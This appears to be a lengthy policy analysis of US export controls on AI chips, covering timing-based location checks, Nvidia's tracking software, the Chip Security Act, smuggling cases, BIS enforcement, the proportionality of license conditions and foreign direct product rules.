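Suppose a license names a data center in Johor and the landmark is in nearby Singapore. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers. The limit would be 1,500 kilometers over a radio link, where signals travel at about 300 kilometers per millisecond. The southern tip of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

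A slow reply proves much less. Congestion or an indirect route can make a chip in Johor appear to be in Shenzhen, and an owner can add delay on purpose. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private high-speed lines could make a distant chip seem close. Those lines can fool a system that assumes ordinary internet speeds, but not one that uses a limit based on the speed of light. That limit is useful only if there are landmarks near the chips. Taipei is less than 200 kilometers from the mainland coast, so a chip there would have to reply to a local landmark in under 2 milliseconds to show that it had not crossed the strait.

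The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably tell Johor Bahru from Singapore. It also can't distinguish between buildings in Johor, so someone still has to visit the site if a license names a particular building.

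The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over 100,000 chips, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, the higher network estimate is $125 per chip per year. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

Anyone who took over a landmark could also falsify its measurements, and anyone who copied a chip's secret key could have an ordinary computer in Johor answer the check in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A chip can't reply while it is in a crate, on a ship or switched off, so the condition should require the owner to get a reply from each chip at set intervals and treat a long silence as grounds for an inspection.

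### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

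Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, about as many as Tencent is renting from Oracle in a single deal. Oracle would not have to use the software because Oracle is an American company. Nvidia also checks some customers' sites after delivery.

The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would make some form of checking compulsory. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Companies would have to tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it belonged, or when someone had tampered with it. The text would allow but not require Commerce to keep a registry of every exported chip's location and user.

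Under the bill, Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be a site audit, a company's certification that it still has all its chips, or a timed reply, so chips wouldn't necessarily have to report their position. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which could give a dishonest owner time to prepare. The original bill of May 2025 gave Commerce only 180 days. Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce wanted them, might not become compulsory until about four years after the act passed.

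The bill is close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed on December 3 to include it, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that the negotiated defense text released on December 8 included the bill, and that both chambers still had to vote.

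The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic representative who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on Foster's account. But it now plans to impose location checks on its own customers, which makes the claim that such checks are infeasible hard to sustain. Some of the bill's supporters also have an interest in it, since three companies that wrote to Congress in its favor develop location technology, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, citing NBC.

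The objections about privacy, security and trust are more serious. Data from a company's servers can show how many chips it has and how busy they are, which the company may not want its supplier to know. Any new function that answers outside messages also gives hackers something to attack. A chip that can only report its position is much safer in this respect than one that can be switched off remotely, and Congress should treat the two separately. Nvidia publishes Fleet Intelligence as open source, so customers can at least inspect it.

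Foreign buyers may still not trust it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking functions and backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the Chip Security Act and two related bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A buyer in Brazil or Indonesia might also prefer a chip that doesn't report to an American company.

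American officials have a different reason for distrust, because Nvidia would be checking customers it wants to sell to. BIS should therefore receive the raw timing results and run some of the landmarks itself.

### Checking users and uses

Location checks can't show who is using a chip. To help find that out, Avellar and Grunewald recommend closer checks on customers in high-risk sales. The seller would collect the names of the buyer's owners, directors and main shareholders, the size of each stake, the intended use and the address of the data center. It would then compare the names with US export and sanctions lists, and use commercial software to trace ownership through company filings. Sellers could start now, because the software already exists. But the software can only find owners who appear in its data, and a check made before the sale won't catch later changes.

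An outside auditor could then confirm that the seller had done these checks. Sellers would upload a report on each large customer, and BIS would compare the reports with licenses and shipping records. This would reveal a delivery of 5,000 chips with no matching report. A buyer could get around this by splitting the order among five companies so that each purchase falls below the reporting threshold.

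BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors and would need one. It should also assign the auditors to companies, because an auditor who depends on a seller for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

Nvidia has started to ask for some of this information itself. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the company requires neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each needs before it allocates any chips. Buyers accept such terms while chips are scarce, but may become less cooperative if supply catches up with demand.

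Use is harder to verify than location or identity. The simplest check is to compare a customer's stated use with its known line of business. An order for thousands of chips from a small biology laboratory, for example, would warrant questions. This check costs little and could begin almost at once, but a front company in a business that needs a lot of computing would pass it. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method low.

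Another suggestion is to audit how much computing each cloud customer has used. The provider multiplies a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds and the number of chips. For 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak for 30 days, the result is about 10^24 operations, or 1 percent of the threshold in the 2025 control on model weights. The provider needs only its allocation logs and billing records. A customer can hide a large project by spreading it over several providers, so providers would have to share information, as banks do about suspected fraud.

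Compliance with the November 2026 rule on remote use is easier to audit because the rule does not count running time. An auditor needs a list of chips and tenants, and reliable information about who owns the tenants.

Neither kind of audit reveals what the computing was for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews ways to find out without reading the customer's data. Software that analyzes power use, network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Even at that accuracy, about half of the flagged jobs could be false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software misclassifies 5 percent of both training runs and other jobs, it will flag about 48 training runs and about 48 other jobs.

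Electricity meters are even less precise. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. That is 1.5 percent of the capacity of a 10-megawatt data center, which is easy to overlook. Chips could instead count their own operations, but Ansari cites estimates that this feature would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so BIS can't rely on it for licenses it issues now.

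### What is known about smuggling

The best-known estimate of chip smuggling comes from a 2025 report by Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and they had to rely on indirect evidence such as press reports of particular deals. The estimate also predates the wide availability of the newest chips and several of the rules now in force.

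The middle of that range is far below the computing power that Chinese companies were renting abroad in 2026, which ServerNews reported as equivalent to 1 million H100s. The two figures cover different years and use different units, but lawful rental was probably the larger source of computing power before the November rule.

Court cases give firmer evidence, but about fewer chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of Nvidia H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through a sham real estate business. The case against the three men linked to Super Micro concerns servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion, according to Sputnik. The guilty pleas make the Hao Global case an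 established finding, while an indictment contains only allegations. The dollar figures in these cases cover only what prosecutors found, so they don't show how much smuggling there is.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, and maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Few people doubted that smuggling happens, and his statements don't establish how much there is or who is responsible.

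US investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting chips to China. Huang disclosed at the hearing that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia staff inspect some servers that were still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a list of customers that Nvidia would not ship to. Both companies deny wrongdoing. The refusal is a strong warning sign but does not prove that the chips went to China. Location software would not have helped with those servers either, because boxed chips can't respond to a location check.

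### What BIS can do about a breach

BIS is a small agency for this work. In 2025 it had more than 500 employees, a budget of about $191 million and roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, only one of whom covered Southeast Asia. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would leave BIS short, and they also blame its outdated technology.

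One officer who inspected two data centers a week could visit about 100 a year, but would have no time left to check the many other controlled goods that pass through Singapore and Malaysia. BIS should therefore leave routine checks to software and private auditors, and send its own officers only when a chip stops reporting, a data center refuses a visit, or someone sends an anonymous tip.

After a resale, it is harder to hold someone responsible for violations. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they knew of the plan or ignored red flags. The reseller is liable wherever it is, because US export law still applies to the goods after they leave the country. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but it may struggle to collect if the company has no assets in the United States. The Justice Department must indict the people behind the company,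 and usually have them extradited, before they can be imprisoned.

BIS can stop future shipments to a company without a foreign court, by issuing a denial order or putting the company on the Entity List. For a growing cloud company, either could cost more than any fine. A broker who set up a company for one deal has no future purchases to lose, so the only remedy is to catch the sale before the chips leave.

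### The three tests at each layer

| Layer and typical duty | Can BIS detect a breach? | Can it reach the responsible party? | Does the penalty outweigh the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker: confirm that exported chips remain in the approved country | Usually, once the chips are online | Yes, for the chip maker; often not, for a foreign reseller | Yes, for the chip maker; often not, for a shell company |
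| Cloud provider: get a license before supplying Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP | Yes for the number of chips; often not for hidden owners | Usually, if the provider needs more American chips | Usually, for a provider that plans to grow |
| Model developer: keep barred users off a hosted model | Rarely | Yes, for an American developer; rarely, for the user | Yes, for the developer; rarely, for the user |
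| Application firm: refuse service to foreign military intelligence | Rarely | Yes, for an American firm | Only if BIS can show that the firm knew |

The chip maker's duty is the easiest to verify and enforce, because Nvidia can run the checks, has a great deal to lose and is within easy reach of American courts. The duty should be to run the checks and report the results. If Nvidia were automatically liable for every stolen chip, it would have a reason not to look for missing ones.

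A cloud provider's chip count is also easy to audit against a numerical threshold, but a tenant's ownership is harder to verify. If a tenant hides its Chinese parent behind two holding companies in different countries, the provider may report the wrong total in good faith. Punishing the provider would do little good unless it had skipped checks that would have found the parent. The condition can therefore be enforced against providers that are careless or knowingly exceed the limit, but much less easily against tenants that conceal their ownership well.

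Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in June 2026, and BIS would have had no better way to tell which of them were foreign. A large fine doesn't help enforce a duty that depends on users' nationality, because a developer that can't comply will either shut down the service or keep running it and hope that nobody notices. BIS could more easily enforce a duty to identify the largest business customers, keep records of suspicious use and report it promptly. An auditor can check whether a developer did those things even if some barred users get through.

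An application firm may serve thousands of small accounts, and the ban on helping military intelligence depends on what the firm knows about them. An officer who uses a translation product under a false name looks like any other subscriber. BIS would probably learn of the breach from an intelligence agency or a former employee, perhaps years later, and would then have to reconstruct what the firm knew. If firms had to keep customer and usage records for five years, BIS could use those records as evidence, and it could check that a firm was keeping them by asking for the file on any one customer.

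## Which conditions are proportionate

A condition has to be worth the burden it imposes as well as enforceable. BIS could easily check whether every foreign laboratory with a single AI chip had hired a night guard, for example, but the guards would protect very little. It helps to ask whether a condition reduces the risk, whether a lighter one would reduce it as much, and whether the reduction justifies the burden, including the burden on customers who lose access to the technology.

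In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act also calls for controls "tailored to focus on those core technologies" that could seriously threaten national security, and executive orders direct agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of their rules. But Congress let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issue export rules without first consulting the public, and because of that exemption, BIS doesn't have to analyze the effects on small businesses either. It therefore prepared no such analysis for the AI Diffusion Rule.

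Location checks are easy to justify. Each year they cost less than half a percent of the price of a $30,000 chip, and they reveal a missing chip sooner than a yearly inspection would. Most other requirements are harder to judge because nobody can put a price on a rival army getting a better model. It is usually more practical to compare two requirements by how much risk each removes for the money.

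### The argument for duties on chip makers and large data centers

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the case for regulating AI through chips. A few companies design and make nearly all advanced chips, officials can count the chips, and a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model. Duties on Nvidia and a few dozen large data centers could therefore cover most large training runs. Covering the same runs further down the supply chain would require duties on thousands of firms.

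The Bureau of Industry and Security made much the same argument in January 2025. It expected leading developers to build clusters many times larger than existing ones by the end of the decade, and reasoned that restricting large clusters would therefore restrict who could train the most advanced models.

The argument is weakest on how customers use the chips, which a chip maker cannot see. Counting chips helps against dangers that grow with the number of chips, such as a rival training a leading model, but it does little against a phishing campaign or a thief who runs a stolen model on 24 chips.

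The computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance is also falling. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace continued, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take about 15 percent as many in November 2026. A Chinese company renting 758 H100s, the most that the November rule allows at one data center without a license, would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but about 19 months to perform 15 percent of that number.

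Whether this defeats the argument depends on the danger. Leading models keep growing too, so limits on chips can keep a follower behind the leader even while both improve. That is valuable if the worry is the military balance between the United States and China. But if the worry is a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the limits only delay when the follower's models acquire it.

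Chinese-made chips are a further problem, because an obligation on Nvidia doesn't cover clusters built from Huawei's chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's Ascend 910C had a rated speed about 80 percent of the H100's, so 200,000 of them would equal roughly 160,000 H100s. Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of 1 million H100s abroad in 2026, according to ServerNews' figures, so American chips still mattered a great deal. However, Kessler had an interest in giving a low number, since it suggested that his agency's controls were working, and Huawei has since had time to expand.

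The case for upstream duties therefore holds for large training runs as long as China cannot make enough of its own chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly describes export controls as "speed bumps" that give the United States limited time to extend its lead.

### Ways to scale a duty to the risk

With a compute threshold, a company can tell whether a duty applies before it buys a chip or starts training, but a fixed threshold goes out of date. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years. After three years at that rate, a limit stated in total processing performance (TPP) would allow less than a quarter as many of the newest chips as when it was set. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should therefore give every threshold a review date.

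**Country tiers** are easy for exporters to apply, but they place the same burden on an honest buyer in a suspect country as on a smuggler. The November 2026 rule added license requirements for five countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence and did not show how much of the problem better enforcement of the existing rules could solve. BIS may have intelligence that it can't publish. The Megaspeed investigation gives some public support for including Singapore and Malaysia, but not Brazil.

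Trusted-recipient status spares validated end users from applying for repeated licenses, but the cost of qualifying is largely fixed, so it suits large companies. CSIS adds that applicants must decide how much confidential business information to show the US government and how much their ties to China are worth.

**Exemptions for small orders** spare buyers who could not do much harm, although a large buyer can split its order. Similar exemptions could lighten the rule that makes foundries presume that an advanced chip is an AI chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors and prototypes made for several customers on a shared wafer. For the prototypes, it suggested a limit of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run.

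The request for small chips is reasonable in the association's narrower fallback version, which excludes chips with high-bandwidth memory or fast connections to other dies. Without that limit, a customer could join many small dies into one powerful product.

BIS can limit a duty to models with a specified capability, such as exploiting unknown flaws in a web browser. This targets the danger most directly, but someone has to train and test the model first. BIS could sensibly use computing power to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which models need protection. This approach would miss small, specialized models trained on biological data, so BIS would need a separate test for those.

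### The AI Diffusion Rule's tiers and caps

The AI Diffusion Rule used nearly all of these measures. Companies based in 18 allied countries could buy chips there without a license if they certified that they would not pass the chips on or rent out enough computing for outsiders to train a controlled model. BIS kept its presumption of denial for arms-embargoed countries and Macau. All other countries, including Poland and India, faced limits on the quantity of chips they could buy.

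| Limit for countries in the middle group | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per recipient per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed chips per country, total for 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved "national" company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved "national" company, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

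Suppose a company in Chile had wanted 5,000 H100s. The exporter would have applied for a license and attached the purchase order. BIS would have presumed approval until licensed sales to Chile reached the cap, and then refused further applications. If the Chilean company had been approved as a national company, its chips would have counted against its own allowance rather than Chile's.

For smaller orders, the buyer only had to buy directly from the exporter, without a distributor, and certify that it was within the yearly limit. The exporter had to notify BIS of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s).

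Companies with "universal" approval could place no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside the allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one non-allied country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could have put 70,000 in Chile, more than the default cap for the whole country.

The small-order limit was well suited to preventing large training runs, because 1,700 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would take nearly five years to perform 10^26 operations. It was less effective against diversion. Small orders did not count toward the national cap, so thirty companies in one country could each have bought 1,700 chips and together acquired more than the cap allowed. CSIS warned that a buyer that had used up its allowance could order through another company, and that BIS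 relied on buyers to report their own totals.

The national cap is harder to defend. It was the same for every country in the middle group, which works out to one H100 for every 11 people in Malta and one for every 29,000 in India. BIS could reply that the cap was based on danger, not need, since a cluster of 50,000 chips is as powerful in Malta as in India. That reasoning applies to 50,000 chips in one Maltese building, which could perform 10^26 operations in about two months, but not to 50,000 spread among Indian hospitals and banks. A limit on each group of linked data centers, like the one BIS adopted in November 2026, would have addressed that danger more directly and burdened fewer buyers.

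Allies objected to the tiers. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were outside the favored group, including Poland, a NATO ally. The European Commission said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. BIS had picked countries based on their safeguards against diversion and how well their companies' use of AI would serve shared security interests. It also let governments outside the group double their caps by giving assurances. But goods move between Germany and Poland without customs checks, so a limit on the Polish side would have been awkward to enforce.

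CSIS, whose authors include a former lawyer for TSMC, also doubted that BIS could run the quotas, because exporters would apply early to hold a place and BIS would have to choose between competing applicants when the cap was nearly full. BIS tried to prevent hoarding by requiring a purchase order and normally limiting licenses to one year, but it allowed orders conditional on the license.

Anthropic also backed the rule in April 2025 and asked for a lower small-order limit to make smuggling harder, though as a competitor of Chinese developers it stood to gain. BIS argued that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in many countries, and that a worldwide license requirement was the best way to see where the chips went. This is a good argument for making sellers report sales worldwide, but a weaker one for capping those sales.

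The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. Six months later, the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At about 56,000 TPP each, those chips total nearly 2 billion TPP, two and a half times the default cap for the whole United Arab Emirates.

### What the conditions cost

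Official estimates of the compliance burden cover little except paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the Diffusion Rule to produce 800 more submissions. At the bureau's standard estimate of 29.6 minutes per license application, these would take about 395 hours, or ten weeks' work for one person. That figure excludes the guards, yearly assessments and separate servers that BIS wanted at approved sites, which would have cost far more than the forms.

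The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted its January 2026 rule on sales to China from the president's deregulation order because the rule's main direct benefit was to national security, but the bureau did not estimate that benefit.

Delay can cost a seller more than the paperwork does. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of license applications of all kinds were stuck at BIS, and that an official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. In fiscal year 2023, BIS had handled 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days. Another 800 would have added about 2 percent, but each would have needed closer review than an ordinary one. Much of the delay in 2025 came from turmoil inside the agency, so better management would have reduced it without weakening any condition.

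The clearest figures for lost sales come from Nvidia. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licenses for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China. Nvidia said this stopped it from shipping $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter, and it forecast about $8 billion in lost revenue for the next. Nvidia opposed the requirement, but it gave these figures to investors and could face legal trouble for misstating them. The figures show the cost of stopping sales, and a condition that lets a sale go ahead should cost much less.

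The Semiconductor Industry Association says that export controls have led many foreign customers to turn to suppliers outside the United States, but it gives no figure for the losses. It reports that about 70 percent of the industry's revenue comes from overseas and that companies spend about 20 percent of revenue on research, so large losses abroad could slow the development of new chips. However, while Nvidia's best chips are scarce, the company can refuse a questionable buyer and often sell the chips to someone else.

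### What the conditions achieve

Controls have limited the quality of the chips China can buy. The MIT study by Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia chips at 23.6 times, and estimated that the recent policy changes could shrink it to 3.54 times. The smaller figure matches the gap between Nvidia's fastest chip of 2025 and the H200, so it assumes that BIS approves H200 sales. Neither figure measures China's total computing power, which also depends on rented, smuggled and Chinese-made chips.

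Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His statement is useful evidence because he had no obvious reason to flatter American policy. However, DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the original controls.

The effect on Chinese models is harder to measure because nobody can observe how good they would have been without the controls. Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed American models in the July 2026 hacking tests, as one would expect if a chip shortage had held Moonshot back, but differences in training data or research methods could also explain the result.

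BIS has done little to fill this gap. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not say how much remote computing was at issue when it announced the November 2026 rule. In March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the Commerce Department to evaluate whether its past chip restrictions had met their goals. The association wants fewer restrictions, but its request was fair. BIS could start by publishing how many chips it licenses, inspects and finds missing each year.

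The available evidence suggests that refusing to sell chips has slowed Chinese developers. There is much less evidence on whether guards, customer checks and reports have stopped diversion where sales were allowed, so the case for requiring them depends mostly on reasoning about how a thief or smuggler would behave.

### The test applied to four organizations

Suppose a university in Santiago buys 200 H100s for its science departments. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips would need about 40 years to perform 10^26 operations, so a rival could not train a leading model on them. Someone could still steal or resell them. A locked room, a list of serial numbers and automatic location checks would address most of that risk.

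Round-the-clock guards would be excessive for the Santiago cluster. If they cost $300,000 a year, that would be $1,500 per chip, compared with $6 per chip at a site with 50,000 chips. Checking the nationality of every student who used the cluster would also be disproportionate, because it would burden many people and barely reduce the risk of theft.

A large cloud provider with 100,000 H100s could supply a leading training run or lose thousands of chips to smugglers. Customer checks, an audited inventory and the site standard are easier to justify for a company this size, because the danger is greater and it can spread the cost over more chips. However, it should not have to investigate every account. If checks began at 76 H100s, a tenth of the November threshold, at most about 1,300 customers could be renting that many at once, even if the company had millions of accounts.

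A frontier developer whose closed model is clearly ahead of every open one should have to protect the weights, test for dangerous abilities before release, and watch its largest accounts for misuse. These duties are expensive, but they fall on a few companies that already spend billions of dollars on their models.

The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable worldwide was disproportionate. A stricter classifier later blocked the reported technique and allowed the service to continue. Even if officials needed time to assess the danger, they could have asked for a short pause on cybersecurity requests, so that people could keep using Fable for unrelated tasks such as translating a lease.

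Suppose a ten-person firm sells a tool for sorting medical records that uses another company's model. A full-time export officer would be a tenth of its staff and have almost nothing to do. The firm can screen customers against sanctions lists automatically, attach a coded user number to each request, keep its records, and respond when the model developer reports a problem. These steps cost little and draw on what the firm knows about its customers.

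Being small should not exempt a firm from every condition. A firm of ten people could sell an AI agent that breaks into company networks, and a single malicious customer could do serious harm with it. That firm should verify each buyer's identity and confirm that the buyer has permission to test the target network, even if this takes up much of one employee's time.

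## Overlap with other export-control rules at home and abroad

A company can satisfy one export rule and still need permission under another. US regulations apply several separate tests to the same shipment, and other governments with jurisdiction over the chips, the buyer or the customer may impose more.

### One order and five tests

Suppose a server maker in California receives an order from a data center in Johor, Malaysia, for servers containing 2,000 H200 chips. A Singaporean company owns the data center and has agreed to rent half of the chips to a video company whose parent is in Beijing.

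The seller first classifies the item. The chips fall under 3A090 and the servers under 4A090, but classification alone does not create a license requirement.

The first license requirement comes from the destination, Malaysia, which is one of the five countries BIS added in November 2026. The server maker has to apply for the license because it is the exporter.

The headquarters of both the owner and the tenant matter. A Chinese parent company would trigger a license requirement and a presumption of denial, but a Singaporean one triggers neither. The tenant does trigger a license requirement, because its 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million and § 744.24 requires a license above 12 million. The server maker must also apply on this ground if it knows about the tenant. If the tenant had signed up after delivery, the duty to apply would have fallen on the owner, the operator or whoever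 else made the transfer.

The seller then checks everyone involved, including the freight forwarder, against the Entity List. A listed tenant is harder to classify, because the list restricts items and the tenant would only log in to the servers. A careful seller would still treat the tenant as an end user of the chips, since the owner ordered them partly for it. In September 2025 BIS applied the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The seller should confirm whether BIS has extended the suspension before relying on names alone.

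Finally, a seller that knows the tenant will train models for a weapons program or for Chinese military intelligence needs a license for any number of chips, and would be very unlikely to get one. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) notes that BIS's May 2025 guidance also covers Americans who give such training any "support", which includes arranging a shipment or performing a contract. An American engineer who installs the servers could therefore need their own permission, separate from the seller's.

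| Test | Singaporean owner | American owner | Who must apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item: 3A090 and 4A090 | No license on this ground alone | Same | Nobody |
| Destination: Malaysia | License | No license if the exporter files reports | Exporter |
| Owner's headquarters | No license | No license | Exporter, if the parent were Chinese |
| Tenant's headquarters, above 12 million TPP | License | License | Exporter; owner or operator if the tenant comes later |
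| Listed parties | License if a party is listed | Same | Exporter |
| End use | License if the exporter knows of a barred use | Same | Exporter, and any American giving support |

The server maker can cover all of these grounds in one application, but it has to disclose the facts behind each. For example, a license to ship servers to Malaysia does not authorize use by a Beijing tenant that the server maker did not disclose to BIS.

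An American owner would avoid the license requirement based on destination but not the one based on the tenant, so this order needs a license either way. If the tenant took only 700 chips, or 11.1 million TPP, an American owner would need no license, but the Singaporean owner still would, even with the same building, chips and Chinese customer.

### How US law reaches foreign-made chips

US law clearly applies to the server maker because it is in California. The foreign direct product rules cover sellers with no such connection to the US. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) explains that under these rules a foreign-produced item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant that depends on them.

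Suppose a Korean company designs an AI chip, has TSMC make it in Taiwan, and sells it to the same data center in Johor. No American company takes part, and the chip never enters the United States. But TSMC's factories use American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, so if the chip is fast enough to fall under 3A090, it is subject to the EAR, and the Korean company must ask BIS for permission to ship it to Malaysia.

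The Korean company could sell the same chip to an ordinary buyer in France without a license. The chip would still be subject to US jurisdiction, which matters if the French buyer later resells it to China or rents it to Chinese customers.

Until January 2025, the rule for AI chips covered higher-risk destinations, plus sales anywhere to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to every destination. When BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it kept this worldwide scope, which Morrison Foerster counts among the major developments in the new rule. BIS probably kept it because of § 744.24, which applies to data centers in any foreign country but only to chips that are subject to the EAR. Without the worldwide scope, a Korean chip sent to France might not have been covered by that section.

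BIS treats chipmaking equipment more leniently than AI chips. In December 2024 it adopted a separate foreign direct product rule for the equipment but exempted shipments from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls. AI chips have no equivalent exemption. The difference makes sense while few governments license AI chips as the United States does, but it also gives other governments less reason to start, because their exporters would still have to apply for a US license.

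### Huawei's Ascend chips

In May 2025, BIS applied the same theory to chips that China makes for itself. Its guidance named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D processors. BIS reasoned that Huawei had very probably designed them with US software or had them made on US equipment, so they were subject to the EAR and needed a license that nobody had obtained. General Prohibition Ten, which bars dealing in an item whose export broke the law, then applies to every later transaction in the chips. According to Crowell & Moring, the rule covers anyone in any country who sells, finances, services or uses them.

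A company can in theory rebut the guidance's presumption by showing that a particular chip was made lawfully, but few buyers could get the necessary evidence from Huawei or its foundry. The same presumption may apply to any chip that meets the 3A090 limits if its designer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The usual license exceptions do not help, because General Prohibition Ten requires its own waiver.

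BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, then softened the announcement to a warning about the risks. It did not change its legal theory. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister said that a local project would install 3,000 Ascend processors, and her office withdrew the statement the next day.

That episode suggests the guidance has force mainly over companies that still hope to buy US chips. A data center in Johor that wants more Nvidia chips has far more to lose by ignoring it than a cloud company in Shenzhen that already cannot buy Nvidia's best ones. BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against US interests even if it has broken no US law. Crowell & Moring compares this to a secondary sanction, a penalty on outsiders for doing business with the real target.

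The guidance would be easier to defend if it covered only sales outside China. Telling a Chinese hospital that it may not use a Chinese chip achieves almost nothing and gives Beijing a good example of American overreach.

### Penalties for countries that tolerate evasion

The November 2026 rule puts pressure on governments as well as companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security says Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict imports from them, require new licenses for advanced chips, or lower their standing in the US export control system. Commerce may also add foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them.

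The threats to add a license requirement or list a company are more credible than the threat to restrict imports. BIS can take either of those steps by itself, and it has done both many times. It has no general power over imports, so another part of the government would have to impose an import restriction under a different law.

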